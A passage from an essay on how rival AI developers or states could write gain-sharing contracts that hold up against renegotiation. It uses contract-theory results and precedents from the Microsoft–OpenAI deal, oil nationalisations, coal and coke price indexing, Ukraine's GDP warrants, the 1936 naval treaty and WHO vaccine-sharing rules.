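Two rivals could turn the idea into a contract by making the promise mutual and tying it to a measured lead. For example, a firm more than four months behind on an agreed test might have to lend the other a fifth of its computing power for safety research. They would still need a way to stop the leader from using the extra chips to extend its lead.

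### What the AGI clause can teach rivals

The history of the AGI clause is fairly encouraging about verification. With each revision, the companies made the test more concrete, gave the decision to someone more neutral, or reduced what depended on it. They ended with dates and a dollar limit, which an accountant can check. But they never sent a declaration to the panel, so nobody knows whether experts could have agreed on a ruling.

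The revenue share may be more informative about renegotiation than the AGI clause. The payment was already indexed to OpenAI's revenue, which grew from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, so a 20 percent share grew from $400 million to over $4 billion. OpenAI could afford the larger bill but still negotiated a cap. This poses a problem for the economist Oliver Hart's theory that indexing reduces the wish to reopen a deal, though OpenAI may have wanted the cap mainly for its stock market listing.

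These few contracts can't show how sharing terms would work in general, because all of them involve OpenAI and much of their wording is secret. There is also no similar partnership with a precise capability milestone for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much of the trouble came from the vagueness of the term AGI. Microsoft might have tried to reopen even a clear clause once it had a veto over a conversion that OpenAI badly needed.

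Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's investor and cloud supplier. When they disagreed about AGI, they could trade cloud purchases, exclusive rights and shares until both were satisfied. Two rival firms or states would have less to trade. Microsoft could also accept a cap on its revenue share more easily because it owned about a quarter of OpenAI and would still gain if AI earned far more than expected. A laggard with no stake in the leader would get nothing beyond the cap.

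## Whether indexing weakens the wish to renegotiate

A party has reason to reopen a deal when fresh bargaining would improve its payment terms by more than it would lose by reopening. Those losses include legal fees, lost cooperation, a damaged reputation and any penalty the party expects a court to impose. The result of fresh bargaining depends on what each side could do without a deal. A leader might still pay a laggard for its chips or patents, or to stop it from rushing out an unsafe system. An index weakens the wish to renegotiate only if it keeps the payment close to what fresh bargaining would give.

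### Surprises about size

Suppose A has won the race, and its gains are equally likely to be $10 billion or $100 billion. Fresh bargaining would give B 15 percent of the gains, an average of $8.25 billion, so the firms might fix the payment at that amount. They could instead agree to give B 20 percent of the gains. Reopening either deal would cost $6 billion.

| A's gains | Fresh bargaining gives B | Fixed payment | Difference | 20 percent share | Difference |
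|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.25 | 6.75 too much | 2 | 0.5 too much |
| 100 | 15 | 8.25 | 6.75 too little | 20 | 5 too much |

The fixed payment fails whether the gains are small or large. If they are small, A spends 6 on reopening the deal to save 6.75, and if they are large, B spends 6 to gain 6.75. No other fixed sum would work, because A would reopen anything above 7.5 when the gains are 10, and B would reopen anything below 9 when they are 100. Neither firm would reopen the 20 percent share in either case, or any other share from 9 to 21 percent. The firms can therefore misjudge the right share by several percentage points and still have a deal that neither would reopen.

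This tolerance shrinks as the gains grow. The 20 percent share is 5 percentage points higher than fresh bargaining would give, which is worth 5 on gains of 100 but 50 on gains of 1,000. With a reopening cost of 6, A would want to renegotiate once its gains passed 120. This may be one reason OpenAI sought a cap on the revenue share it owed Microsoft. If reopening cost 6 percent of the gains, the 20 percent share would hold at any size. A contract could move closer to this by also setting the penalty for breach as a percentage of the gains.

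### Shifts in power

In the table, the gains vary but B's bargaining position doesn't. Suppose instead that winning makes A so strong that it would concede only 2 percent of the gains in a new negotiation. If the gains are 100, A owes B 20 under the existing deal but would owe only 2 after renegotiating. The saving of 18 is three times the cost of reopening the deal, so A reopens it. If the gains are only 10, A would save 1.8, which is less than the cost of reopening, so it keeps the deal. The share therefore fails to prevent renegotiation when the gains are largest.

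Better measurement wouldn't help, because both firms may agree that the gains are exactly 100. A lower share wouldn't help either, because no single share would hold both when winning strengthens A and when it doesn't. A would accept paying at most 8 percent in the first case, and B would reopen anything below 9 percent in the second.

The lead-based payment in the first example of A and B makes the temptation to renegotiate stronger. After a rout, bargaining the payment down from 32 to 2 would save the leader 30 before costs, compared with 18 under the 20 percent share.

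The shift could be larger between states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is what the paper calls the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Reputation may also matter less, since states usually hold one another to account over repeated dealings, and a dominant state might not need its rivals' goodwill. The leading state's aims can also change, because the officials who signed the agreement may have left or may want more once they have more power.

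Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rivals are unsure how powerful AI would make the leader, or expect to catch up later. A temporary lead would help a sharing contract too, because a leader that expects to need the laggard in five years has a reason to keep paying. A sharing contract also has lower stakes than national survival, so a smaller penalty might be enough.

The laggard can foresee this problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) considers a weak party that must promise a stronger one a share of future benefits to avoid a fight. If power shifts far and fast enough, the weak party is certain to want to break its promise once it becomes strong. The other party foresees this and uses its power while it still can. In the example, B knows it can count on at most 8 of the 20 that A has promised. If B could secure 12 now by cutting off A's supply of chips, the promise of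 20 would not deter it, but a credible promise of 13 would.

The same doubt weakens the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that sharing the prize would remove the pressure to deploy early. If A would concede only 2 percent after winning, B could count on 8 percent of gains of 100, whether the contract promised it 20 percent or 50.

### The range of prices that holds

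In *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points* (2009), Oliver Hart derives a version of the reopening condition for a buyer and a seller who agree on a price before they know the product's value to the buyer, v, or its cost to the seller, c. Both later learn v and c but cannot prove them in court.

To gain fully from the deal, each side must also help the other in ways that no contract can list, such as sharing useful information or answering calls promptly. Hart assumes that people do this willingly if they get what the contract promised. If one side resorts to hold-up, threatening to stop cooperating unless the price changes, the relationship turns cold. The two still trade, but they do only what they have to and lose a fraction λ of the total gain v − c. They split the rest evenly after allowing for what each could earn elsewhere.

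The seller holds up the buyer if the price is below pL, and the buyer holds up the seller if it is above pH:

pL = c + rs + G/2

pH = v − rb − G/2

Here rb and rs are what the buyer and seller could earn without each other, and G = (1 − λ)(v − c) − rb − rs is what remains for them to split after a quarrel. The two prices are λ(v − c) apart.

Suppose the product is worth 20 and costs 10, a quarrel destroys 20 percent of the gain, and neither side could earn anything elsewhere. Then G, the gain left after a quarrel, is 8, and neither side reopens a price from 14 to 16. If the product's value rises to 40, G becomes 24 and the range becomes 22 to 28, so the seller would demand more than a fixed price of 15. If a public index tracks the value, the contract can set the price at 15 when the value is 20 and at 25 when it is 40, and neither side reopens it.

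Hart proves that an indexed price works better than a fixed one whenever the best price changes with the index. This holds even if the index is imperfect, though only a perfect index is sure to prevent every hold-up. The result helps explain why coal suppliers and their customers often index prices.

The theory fits rival AI firms less well than it fits a buyer and seller, who damage a relationship they both find useful when they quarrel. A leader that only sends money to a laggard loses little if they quarrel. If a quarrel did no damage at all, λ would be zero and the range would shrink to a single price, so almost any surprise would make one side want to renegotiate. Rivals would have more to lose if they also depended on each other for chips or safety research.

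Hart also assumes that no court can tell who caused the hold-up. If a court could tell, the parties could set damages high enough to prevent it. A court can usually see whether a firm has paid an agreed sum, so two firms under a strong legal system may not need an index to keep their deal in place, though they would still need one to share the risk. Hart's assumption is more realistic for states, and for firms that can evade the deal less obviously, such as by limiting auditors' access or disputing the meaning of gross profit.

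Indexing a price to things the parties can't measure objectively also leads to arguments and grudging cooperation, Hart warns in the 2007 draft of the same paper. An unverifiable index would so do little to reduce the wish to renegotiate. Hart also mentions a company that promises its employees large rewards for success, then is tempted to break its promise when the rewards turn out to be huge. Those rewards already depend on success, so indexing alone does not remove the temptation.

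The parties could avoid needing an outsider to verify the gains by agreeing on a range of payments and choosing one later. In the example where B's bargaining share stays at 15 percent, the contract might require A to pay between 7.5 and 9. If the gains are 10, A will reopen anything above 7.5, so the firms settle on 7.5. If the gains are 100, B will reopen anything below 9, so they settle on 9. But if the gains are 50, neither firm will reopen any payment in the range, and they will argue about which to choose. Hart notes that a wider range prevents more hold-ups but causes more of these arguments.

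Hart also suggests allowing renegotiation when an index reaches an upper or lower limit, because neither side would then see a request for talks as hostile. Rivals might schedule talks for when gains pass 120, which is when A would otherwise reopen the 20 percent share. But if A had become much stronger by then, it could use the talks to bargain B down to 2 percent.

### Handing over assets in advance

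Ownership can partly replace an index. When the product's value rises to 40 in Hart's example, the seller can demand more because the buyer has no alternative. Suppose instead that the buyer owns the machinery that makes the product and could earn 14 without the seller when the value is 40, but nothing when it is 20. At the higher value, G falls from 24 to 10, and the range of prices that hold becomes 15 to 21 instead of 22 to 28. This overlaps with the normal range of 14 to 16, so a fixed price of 15.5 works in both cases.

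Hart finds that the buyer should own all the assets if only the buyer's value is uncertain. When the seller's costs also vary, taking assets from the seller leaves it with no alternative, which makes it easier to exploit when its costs are unusually low. Joint ownership can be best when the main uncertainty is what each side could earn elsewhere.

The lesson for two AI firms is to give each side something that becomes more valuable when the other wins, such as shares. Suppose each firm gives the other's investors 20 percent of its shares before the race. If firm A then gains 100 and firm B gains nothing, B's investors have a claim on 20. The split is the same as under the flat share, but B's investors no longer depend on A to hand over a fifth of its gains after winning. To get the 20 back, A would have to cancel or dilute their shares, which would alarm its other investors too.

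B's investors would already own the shares when any new bargaining began, so as long as the law protects shareholders, A cannot bargain them down to 2 by threatening not to share. The arrangement still needs rules against moving profits out of the company or never paying dividends. Competition authorities might also object, because investors who own part of both firms gain less when one beats the other.

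Swapping equal numbers of chips would achieve nothing, because each firm would have as many as before. A state that was pulling ahead could instead send chips to its rival before its lead became decisive. Chips on foreign soil would be harder for it to take back than shares in a company under its own laws. But chips quickly become outdated, and they would help the rival catch up, which the leading state may not want.

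### Would a leader leave the Windfall Clause?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack ask whether firms would abandon the clause once they learned who was ahead. They add the clause to an earlier model of an AI race. Each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety puts a firm at a disadvantage. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

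A firm's enmity, e, measures how bad it would find a rival's victory compared with a disaster, so at 0.5 it considers losing half as bad as a disaster. When the firms know each other's capabilities, a leader with a capability lead of Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is barely ahead takes large risks.

Because the firms care somewhat about the causes that receive the winner's donation, the clause narrows the gap between winning and losing. The laggard rushes less, and the leader can be more careful. The clause applies only if every firm has joined.

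The main example has two firms, with μ = 2 and e = 0.5. Before they know their capabilities, both would agree to donate the entire prize if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. The table applies the model's formulas to a leader that values a donated dollar at exactly 60 cents. The prize is worth 1, and each payoff accounts for the risk of disaster.

| Leader's capability lead | Payoff with no clause | Payoff if the winner donates everything | Payoff under the leader's favourite clause |
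|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 (donate 87%) |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 (donate 71%) |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.83 (donate 42%) |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 (donate nothing) |

With a lead of 0.2 and no clause, the leader has a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster. It would rather donate everything than have no clause, but it would prefer to donate less. It most prefers the weakest clause that makes the race completely safe.

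Bova, Müller and Harack conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw. Their argument rests largely on how often a leader would accept some clause, rather than how often it would keep the one it signed. With a lead of 0.35, the leader would accept a 42 percent donation but would rather have no clause than donate everything. In the main example, the leader is more than 0.3 ahead about 72 percent of the time, and would then prefer to leave a clause that takes the whole prize. It would prefer to leave a clause that takes half the prize 64 percent of the time.

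The result is more encouraging in close races. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the leader would prefer to leave the full clause just 16 percent of the time, because a firm that is only slightly ahead has more to gain from calming its rival.

Even then, the leader makes this choice during the race, before any profits arrive, and keeps the clause because it still makes a disaster less likely. After a safe finish, the leader already has that benefit, and its payoff is 1 if it breaks its promise or 0.60 if it donates everything, however large its lead was. In the model, firms therefore have a reason to stay in the clause while they are racing, but not to pay after they win. Bova, Müller and Harack acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and they leave repeated renegotiation to later research.

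### When extra terms backfire

If indexing helps, the parties might want to add more triggers and indices to cover more outcomes, but proposing a term can reveal what a firm privately expects. If A asks for a large payment should it fall a year behind, B may conclude that A's latest training run has gone badly and offer worse terms elsewhere in the contract. A confident firm might therefore ask for less protection than it wants.

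*Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (Spier 1992) shows that private information makes contracts less complete when terms are costly to write or enforce. For example, suppose full protection is worth 3 to A, and drafting and checking the clause costs 1. A would include the clause if B already knew A's prospects. But if A can show confidence only by accepting limited protection worth 0.8, the clause is worth less than it costs, and A drops it. If drafting and checking cost close to zero, A would keep the limited protection.

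Private information about the index can block a deal even when the indexing clause costs nothing to write. Hartman-Glaser and Hébert (2019), in *The Insurance is the Lemon*, study lenders who know whether an index tracks the risk a borrower wants to insure against. In their example, a borrower who takes a dollar can either repay a dollar, or repay $2.67 if the index shows good times and nothing if it shows bad times. Good and bad times are equally likely, so the borrower repays $1.33 on average with the indexed loan, including 33 cents for the insurance.

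The borrower values money three times as much in bad times. If the index is accurate, the indexed loan is better for the borrower, and the lender just breaks even after accounting for its dislike of risk. If the index is useless, the borrower pays 33 cents for nothing and the lender keeps it as profit. So a lender has more reason to offer the indexed loan when the index is useless, and a borrower who suspects this may refuse it.

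An AI firm that proposes a benchmark would face the same suspicion, since it may know that its unreleased model does unusually badly on it. Competing lenders can sometimes overcome the problem, because a borrower can learn from several offers. Two rivals negotiating alone have no other offers to learn from, but they could ask a neutral testing organisation to choose the benchmark.

A term can also cause arguments about outcomes it doesn't cover. *More Is Less*, by Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, explains this with a contract for a product that sometimes needs an extra component. Their example can be adapted to a leader, A, that rents computing power from a laggard, B. Under the contract, A buys extra computing power for 10 when demand is unusually high. High demand includes two cases that an outsider can't tell apart. In one, the extra power costs B 6 and is worth 10 to A. In the other, it costs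 B 10 and is worth 14 to A.

Later, something happens that the contract doesn't mention, and A needs extra power that costs B 40 and is worth 50. If both firms think an even split is fair and the contract has no clause about high demand, they agree on 45. The clause gives each of them a different precedent:

- B points to the first case, in which it would have made a profit of 4. The total gain is now 6 larger, so B wants half of that as well, or 47 in all.
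- A points to the second case, in which B would have made no profit. It offers B only half of the additional 6, or 43 in all.

They may still settle on 45, but each now feels that the other has taken 2 too much, and both cooperate less.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find that the clause is worth having if the event is precise enough to give both sides the same precedent. The exception is that even a precise clause can make it harder to bargain over an outcome whose gains are less than half of those the clause covers. A clause written for a trillion-dollar windfall could therefore complicate talks about a much smaller one.

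The clause is also worth having if the parties disagree so strongly about what is fair that another precedent can hardly make matters worse. AI rivals may well be in this position, which strengthens the case for settling terms in advance. A percentage of a verifiable quantity, such as gross profit above a forecast, would leave them fewer gaps to argue over than a list of milestones, because one formula covers every size of gain. They would still have to bargain over events the formula doesn't address, such as a government taking control of the leader.

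## How indexed agreements in other fields have held up

Governments have often taken control of valuable companies, especially in the oil industry. Their contracts with foreign oil companies are a useful test of indexing because anyone can look up the price of oil, but the government that signs the contract also runs the courts and police that would enforce it.

### Oil contracts when prices rise

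The economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied 73 nationalisations of foreign oil producers between 1960 and 2002 and summarised the results for VoxEU. Most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalisations almost stopped after prices fell in the 1980s and resumed when prices recovered in the 2000s. The published paper, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, extends the data to 2006 and finds that even within a single country, nationalisation is more likely when prices are high and institutions are weak.

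Everyone in these cases knew the price of oil. A government that wanted more money at high prices could have agreed in advance on a tax that rose with the price. But it would have been enforcing an agreement to which it was also a party, so it could still have taken the rest of the money later. Some governments also gave reasons other than the price for reopening a deal. In 2006 a Russian environmental agency threatened to withdraw Shell's licence for the Sakhalin-2 field, and Shell then sold a controlling stake to the state gas company, Gazprom.

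Most oil contracts raise the government's income when the oil price rises. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, calculated how much of each extra dollar in the price of a barrel goes to the government under 2,468 contracts in 38 countries. They used an energy consultancy's oil tax software.

| Country | Government's share of an extra dollar at $60 a barrel | At $100 a barrel |
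|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 39 cents | 39 cents |
| Kazakhstan | 51 cents | 54 cents |
| Norway | 63 cents | 63 cents |
| Angola | 65 cents | 76 cents |

In almost every country, as in the first three, the share hardly changes as the price rises. Angola is the one clear exception because its tax depends on the company's rate of return.

If the government takes 50 cents of each dollar, a rise in the oil price from $60 to $100 gives each side another $20 a barrel. The government could also gain the company's extra $20 by seizing the field. A flat share therefore has the same problem as A and B's 20 percent deal, because the amount at stake grows with the gains.

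Steeper taxes at high prices would reduce a government's temptation to seize the field, but Stroebel and van Benthem suggest reasons why such taxes are rare. Governments tend to reuse taxes they already have, and high rates encourage companies to move profits abroad. A government that asks for a special clause on high prices may also reveal that it has thought about seizing the field.

### Contracts that governments sometimes break

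An oil company can insure a government against cheap oil by paying it more than the oil is worth when prices are low and keeping some of the money when prices are high. The government is then in the same position as an AI leader that has agreed to share, because it has promised to give up money when it does best.

Stroebel and van Benthem show why even a well-designed contract of this kind may end with the government seizing the oil field. In a simplified version, a barrel is equally likely to be worth $40 or $100, and production costs nothing. Seizing the field usually costs the government the equivalent of $20 a barrel in lawsuits, lost reputation and less efficient production. One time in ten it costs only $10, and the company cannot tell when. The table shows three contracts.

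| Contract | Government receives when oil is at $40 | Government receives when oil is at $100 | Does it seize the field at $100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full insurance | 70 | 70 | Always |
| Safe | 50 | 90 | Never |
| Risky | 58 | 80 | One time in ten |

No company would offer full insurance, because the government would seize the field whenever oil was expensive. The company breaks even on the other two contracts. Under the risky one, it loses $18 a barrel when oil is cheap, and when oil is expensive it makes $20 a barrel nine times out of ten. A government that values money at its square root, as in the first example of A and B, slightly prefers the risky contract, because the extra $8 when oil is cheap is worth more to it than the income it gives up when oil is expensive.

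A sharing contract that no AI leader would ever break might likewise give laggards too little to be worth signing. But a large oil company has many contracts and can absorb an occasional seizure, while a laggard may have only one contract and no later race in which to make up the loss.

The contracts in the data fit this theory reasonably well. Countries with stronger legal constraints on their leaders get more insurance. Where those constraints are one standard deviation stronger, the government's share of each extra dollar is about 5 cents lower. Many other things affect these contracts, so Stroebel and van Benthem call the evidence suggestive.

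They also estimated a country's chance of seizing oil assets in a given year. A typical rise in the oil price adds 0.84 percentage points, although this effect was too small to distinguish from zero in two of their six calculations. A typical increase in the country's past oil production, which they use as a measure of its expertise, adds 0.79 points. The result for expertise is more worrying for AI, because a government that can run its own oil fields has less need of the foreign company, and a leader that has won the AI race may need the laggard even less.

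Power also shifted in the 1970s, when oil fields became easier to seize. Before then, the threat of military force had made seizure impractical, according to *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022). The paper compares fields before and after this change and finds that investment, production and tax payments came about two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones.

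Delaying part of what each side provides can make a contract self-enforcing. If a company brings in its equipment slowly and its taxes rise over time, a government that seizes the field early loses the years when taxes would have been highest. An AI laggard could do the same by supplying chips, data or engineers in instalments, each conditional on the leader having made the previous payment. This protects the laggard only while the leader still needs what it supplies.

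Oil agreements are the closest precedent for a state that has won the AI race, because high prices strengthen the government and no higher authority can make it pay. But oil states usually remained weaker than the companies' home countries and still wanted foreign investment. A dominant AI power might have neither of these reasons for restraint.

### Coal and coke prices that drifted

Companies that run mines and power stations can seldom ignore a court, so their contracts are better evidence of what happens when both sides can be held to a deal but its index stops matching the market.

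Joskow (1987), in *Price control in long term contracts*, examined contracts between American coal suppliers and electric utilities. Most set a base price and adjusted it by a formula, or passed on the supplier's costs. On average, prices followed large changes in the cost of supplying coal, but prices in some contracts followed the market value of coal very poorly. A price tied to miners' wages and fuel costs, for example, can keep rising while a glut pushes the market price down.

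*Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution* reports that the average coal contract shortened from about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 years in the 1990s, and that these contracts typically include clauses to reopen the terms at regular intervals. AI rivals cannot safely copy the shorter contracts, because a sharing deal is useless if it expires before one of them pulls ahead.

Petroleum coke contracts show more of what firms did when an index failed. Coke is a solid by-product of oil refining, and aluminium makers use a purified form in their smelters. *Quantity and Price Adjustment in Long-Term Contracts* (Goldberg and Erickson, 1987) studies about 90 contracts collected by the US Federal Trade Commission, about 80 percent of those written in the country between 1946 and 1973.

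The largest buyer, Great Lakes Carbon, indexed the price in over half of its contracts before 1973, nearly always to the price of the crude oil that the refinery used. Most of these contracts also had a price ceiling and floor. In one from 1968, the price started at $10.50 a ton and could not go above $15 or below $7.

Crude oil is easy to price, but its price is a poor guide to the price of coke, which made up less than 3 percent of the value of a barrel. When the coke market slumped between 1962 and 1965, several refineries voluntarily charged Great Lakes less than their contracts allowed. The firms then largely gave up on the index. Only three of the fourteen Great Lakes contracts from 1966 to 1973 used an index, and seven left the price to negotiation.

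The price of coke rose from about $13 a ton in 1973 to $60 in 1979. About half of the new Great Lakes contracts still had an index, but firms now used it as a starting point for bargaining rather than a substitute for it. Some contracts scheduled new talks every three to six months. Others let either firm ask for talks once the indexed price had moved about 15 percent from its initial level, and if the talks failed, the contract ended three months later.

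Great Lakes and the oil company Texaco also kept trading while they argued. When they missed a 1974 deadline to agree on a price, Great Lakes went on paying the old price, and they later applied the new one retroactively. Two of their contracts took effect on 1 January although nobody signed them until 26 August. AI rivals could also keep trading during a dispute by paying an undisputed amount at once and settling the rest after a ruling.

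The aluminium company Kaiser tried a different index, the list price that Great Lakes published for purified coke. In the early 1980s the market price fell by 30 to 40 percent, but Great Lakes did not change its list price. Kaiser switched to the prices from its own sales, which it could manipulate more easily but which were closer to the market price. An AI contract that used a company's published prices would have the same weakness if the company's large customers paid much less.

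Aluminium companies with fixed-price contracts got a windfall when coke prices rose. Most agreed to pay more anyway, which probably helped them secure future supplies. The one exception involved a plant that Harvey Aluminum, later Martin Marietta, had built on land owned by its coke supplier, the oil company Richfield. The two companies never renegotiated the price. When the contract expired, Richfield took back the land and had the plant removed, which others in the industry considered a waste.

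In most of these cases the problem started with the index, and few firms refused to pay what they owed. The firms could renegotiate without much conflict because both sides wanted to keep trading and neither had become much stronger than the other. Great Lakes also dealt with many refineries, so it benefited from a reputation for fairness. An AI leader that no longer expects to deal with the laggard would lack this incentive to be fair.

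### Ukraine's payment for recovering

Ukraine's GDP warrants show how an accurately measured index can trigger payments at a bad time. Komersant's *Ukraine completes restructuring of 2015 GDP warrants* explains that Ukraine issued them after its 2015 debt crisis and promised investors large payments if the economy recovered quickly. Like Argentina's, they went to creditors who had accepted losses on their bonds.

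Ukraine owed nothing for a year in which real GDP grew by less than 3 percent or GDP was below $125.4 billion. Otherwise, it owed 15 percent of the value of growth between 3 and 4 percent, and 40 percent of the value of growth above 4 percent. Payment came due about two years later. Payments through 2025 were capped at 1 percent of GDP, but later payments had no cap. The table shows the uncapped bill on a GDP of $200 billion if investors held all the original warrants.

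| Growth in the year | Share of GDP owed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | $0 |
| 4% | 0.15% | $0.3 billion |
| 6% | 0.95% | $1.9 billion |
| 10% | 2.55% | $5.1 billion |

Growth of 10 percent would be extraordinary in most years, but not when an economy is recovering from a war. Ukraine's economy shrank by almost 29 percent in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, and grew by a little over 5 percent in 2023. It was still about a quarter smaller than in 2021, but 2023 counted as a success under the formula, so Ukraine owed more than $600 million. It did not pay when the money fell due in June 2025.

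The problem with Ukraine's contract was its formula, not the statistics. It measured growth from one year to the next, but what mattered to Ukraine was whether it had become richer than before the war. The contract also set its minimum GDP in current dollars, so inflation could push GDP above it without any real recovery. Argentina's contract had its faults, but it compared real GDP with a path set in advance. An AI treaty could avoid Ukraine's problem by counting only output above its previous peak. Otherwise, a state might owe its rival money for rebuilding after a disaster.

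Ukraine left the warrants out of its $20 billion debt restructuring in 2024 because they were complex and could require large payments after the war, UNN reported, citing Bloomberg. The holders therefore had to bargain separately, and they pressed for better terms. They included Aurelius Capital, one of the funds that sued Argentina over its warrants.

Under a deal reached in December 2025, Ukraine exchanged GDP-linked warrants with a face value of $2.635 billion for $3.497 billion of bonds due in 2032, plus small amounts of other bonds, according to Ukrainian News. Investors backed the exchange with 99.06 percent support, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants*. The ministry had estimated that the warrants could cost $6 billion to $20 billion through 2041, depending on growth. It had reason to stress the danger, but even its lower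 estimate was well above the face value of the new bonds, which doesn't include the interest they pay.

The holders gave up the chance of larger payments in a boom for a nearly fixed amount, much as Microsoft did when it accepted a cap on its share of OpenAI's revenue. They also prepared for another attempt to reopen the deal. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Ukraine immediately owes holders of the new bonds a set recovery amount if it misses a payment on the bonds or includes them in another restructuring.

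Ukraine missed its payment after becoming weaker, which is little evidence of how a triumphant AI leader would behave. But it shows that a contract can come under pressure when the payer is too poor, as well as when it is too strong. Ukraine's cap on payments was temporary and due to expire just when reconstruction might have produced the country's fastest growth, so both parties to an AI deal might prefer a permanent cap from the start.

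### The naval escalator clause

The naval treaties between the world wars were meant to stop an arms race outright, and one of them, the Second London Naval Treaty, included a clause for what to do if the race resumed. The United States, Britain and France signed it in March 1936, agreeing to limit battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Japan had walked out of the conference in January, so the signatories needed a way to respond if it built bigger ships.

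The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 had two triggers for loosening its limits. The limit on gun calibre would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not accepted it by April 1937. Under Article 25, the escalator clause, if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, each signatory could exceed them as far as it thought its own security required. It first had to notify and consult the other signatories, to keep the increase small.

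The gun trigger needed no inspectors, since everyone could see whether Japan had accepted by the deadline. Japan did not, and the United States switched its next battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain kept 14-inch guns because it had needed to order them earlier to have its new ships ready in time. A right may be worth little if it arrives after a party has committed its money. A party that is behind in AI could face the same problem if a contract released extra chips to it only after it had designed its next training run around a smaller number.

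The size trigger was much harder to verify. Japan began building the battleship Yamato in November 1937, behind screens and under heavy secrecy. In February 1938 the three signatories told Japan that they had heard persistent reports of ships above the limit and would have to assume the reports were true unless Japan gave them explicit assurances. Japan refused to disclose its plans, arguing that limits on the size of ships were unfair without limits on the size of whole fleets.

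The signatories invoked the clause on 31 March without proof of what Japan was building, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan's Yamato displaced about 64,000 tons and carried guns of just over 18 inches. The signatories were right that Japan had exceeded the limit but badly underestimated by how much.

Refusing to answer worked as a trigger because the clause let each signatory judge its own security needs, and no court could demand evidence. A sharing contract would work the same way if it treated a leader that refused to admit auditors as having reached the milestone. That rule would settle whether the leader owed a lump sum but not the size of its lead, so a payment based on the lead would also need a default amount.

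The clause also required nothing of Japan. It allowed the other countries to build bigger ships, which Japan could not block by refusing to cooperate. An AI agreement could give a laggard similar powers, such as stopping chip deliveries or exceeding an agreed limit on training. These powers would help only a laggard with its own chips or laboratories. Using them would also speed up the race and give the laggard none of the leader's gains.

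Japan differs from an AI leader in two important ways. It was not a party to the treaty, so it broke no promise under it. Its economy was also far smaller than that of the United States, which could match Japan ship for ship. If Japan had been the stronger power, permission to compete with it would have been worth much less.

### A share of vaccines in a pandemic

Countries have also tried to secure a share of a product before anyone knows how much of it will be made. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a deadly bird flu virus because companies might use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires vaccine makers that receive flu samples through WHO's network to sign contracts in advance. Each maker chooses at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least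 10 percent of its pandemic vaccines as it produces them, reserving at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

Basing the commitment on current production avoids having to forecast demand. A factory that makes 50 million doses a month and has promised to donate 10 percent would deliver 5 million that month, and 10 million the next month if production doubled. Timing matters as much as quantity, since doses that arrive after rich countries have vaccinated everyone may come too late. Likewise, an AI laggard might want immediate access to a new model instead of a share of the profits two years later.

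Counting doses is fairly easy, and a public declaration of a pandemic starts the obligation. Nobody has tested whether the makers would deliver, because the framework did not exist during the last flu pandemic, in 2009, and did not cover Covid-19.

Earlier experience suggests that a government might stop a company from delivering what it promised, even if the company is willing. In 2009 Australia made its vaccine manufacturer CSL supply Australians before exporting to the United States. In 2021 India largely halted vaccine exports during a severe wave of Covid-19, although the Serum Institute of India had promised doses to COVAX, which supplied poorer countries. Drug companies remain subject to the law in a pandemic, and their governments want the product for themselves. An AI company might face the same pressure if it owed a foreign rival chips, money or access to a powerful model. Firms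 in different countries would therefore need their governments' agreement as well as each other's.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, extends the idea beyond flu. WHO members adopted it on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests. They would donate at least half of that share (10 percent of production) and reserve the rest for sale at affordable prices.

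Those terms are not yet in force, because countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on how to share pathogens and the products that companies make from them. They missed their original May 2026 target. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that talks in September ended without consensus, though delegates thought they were getting closer. In November, members repeated their commitment to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

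Negotiators have not settled which pathogens the system covers. The draft that Ramakrishnan quotes includes any with the potential to spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Judging that potential requires a forecast, as did judging AI systems' "ability to generate" profits under OpenAI's old test for AGI. Negotiators have considered adding a risk assessment and a list of examples, and leaving out flu, which already has its own framework.

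Another problem is proving that a company benefited from what others shared. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing for the access-to-medicines group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that tracking the use of each sample or genetic sequence may be impractical. A manufacturer can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, so withholding it gives countries little leverage. Love would instead enforce the obligation when a company asks governments to authorise and buy its product.

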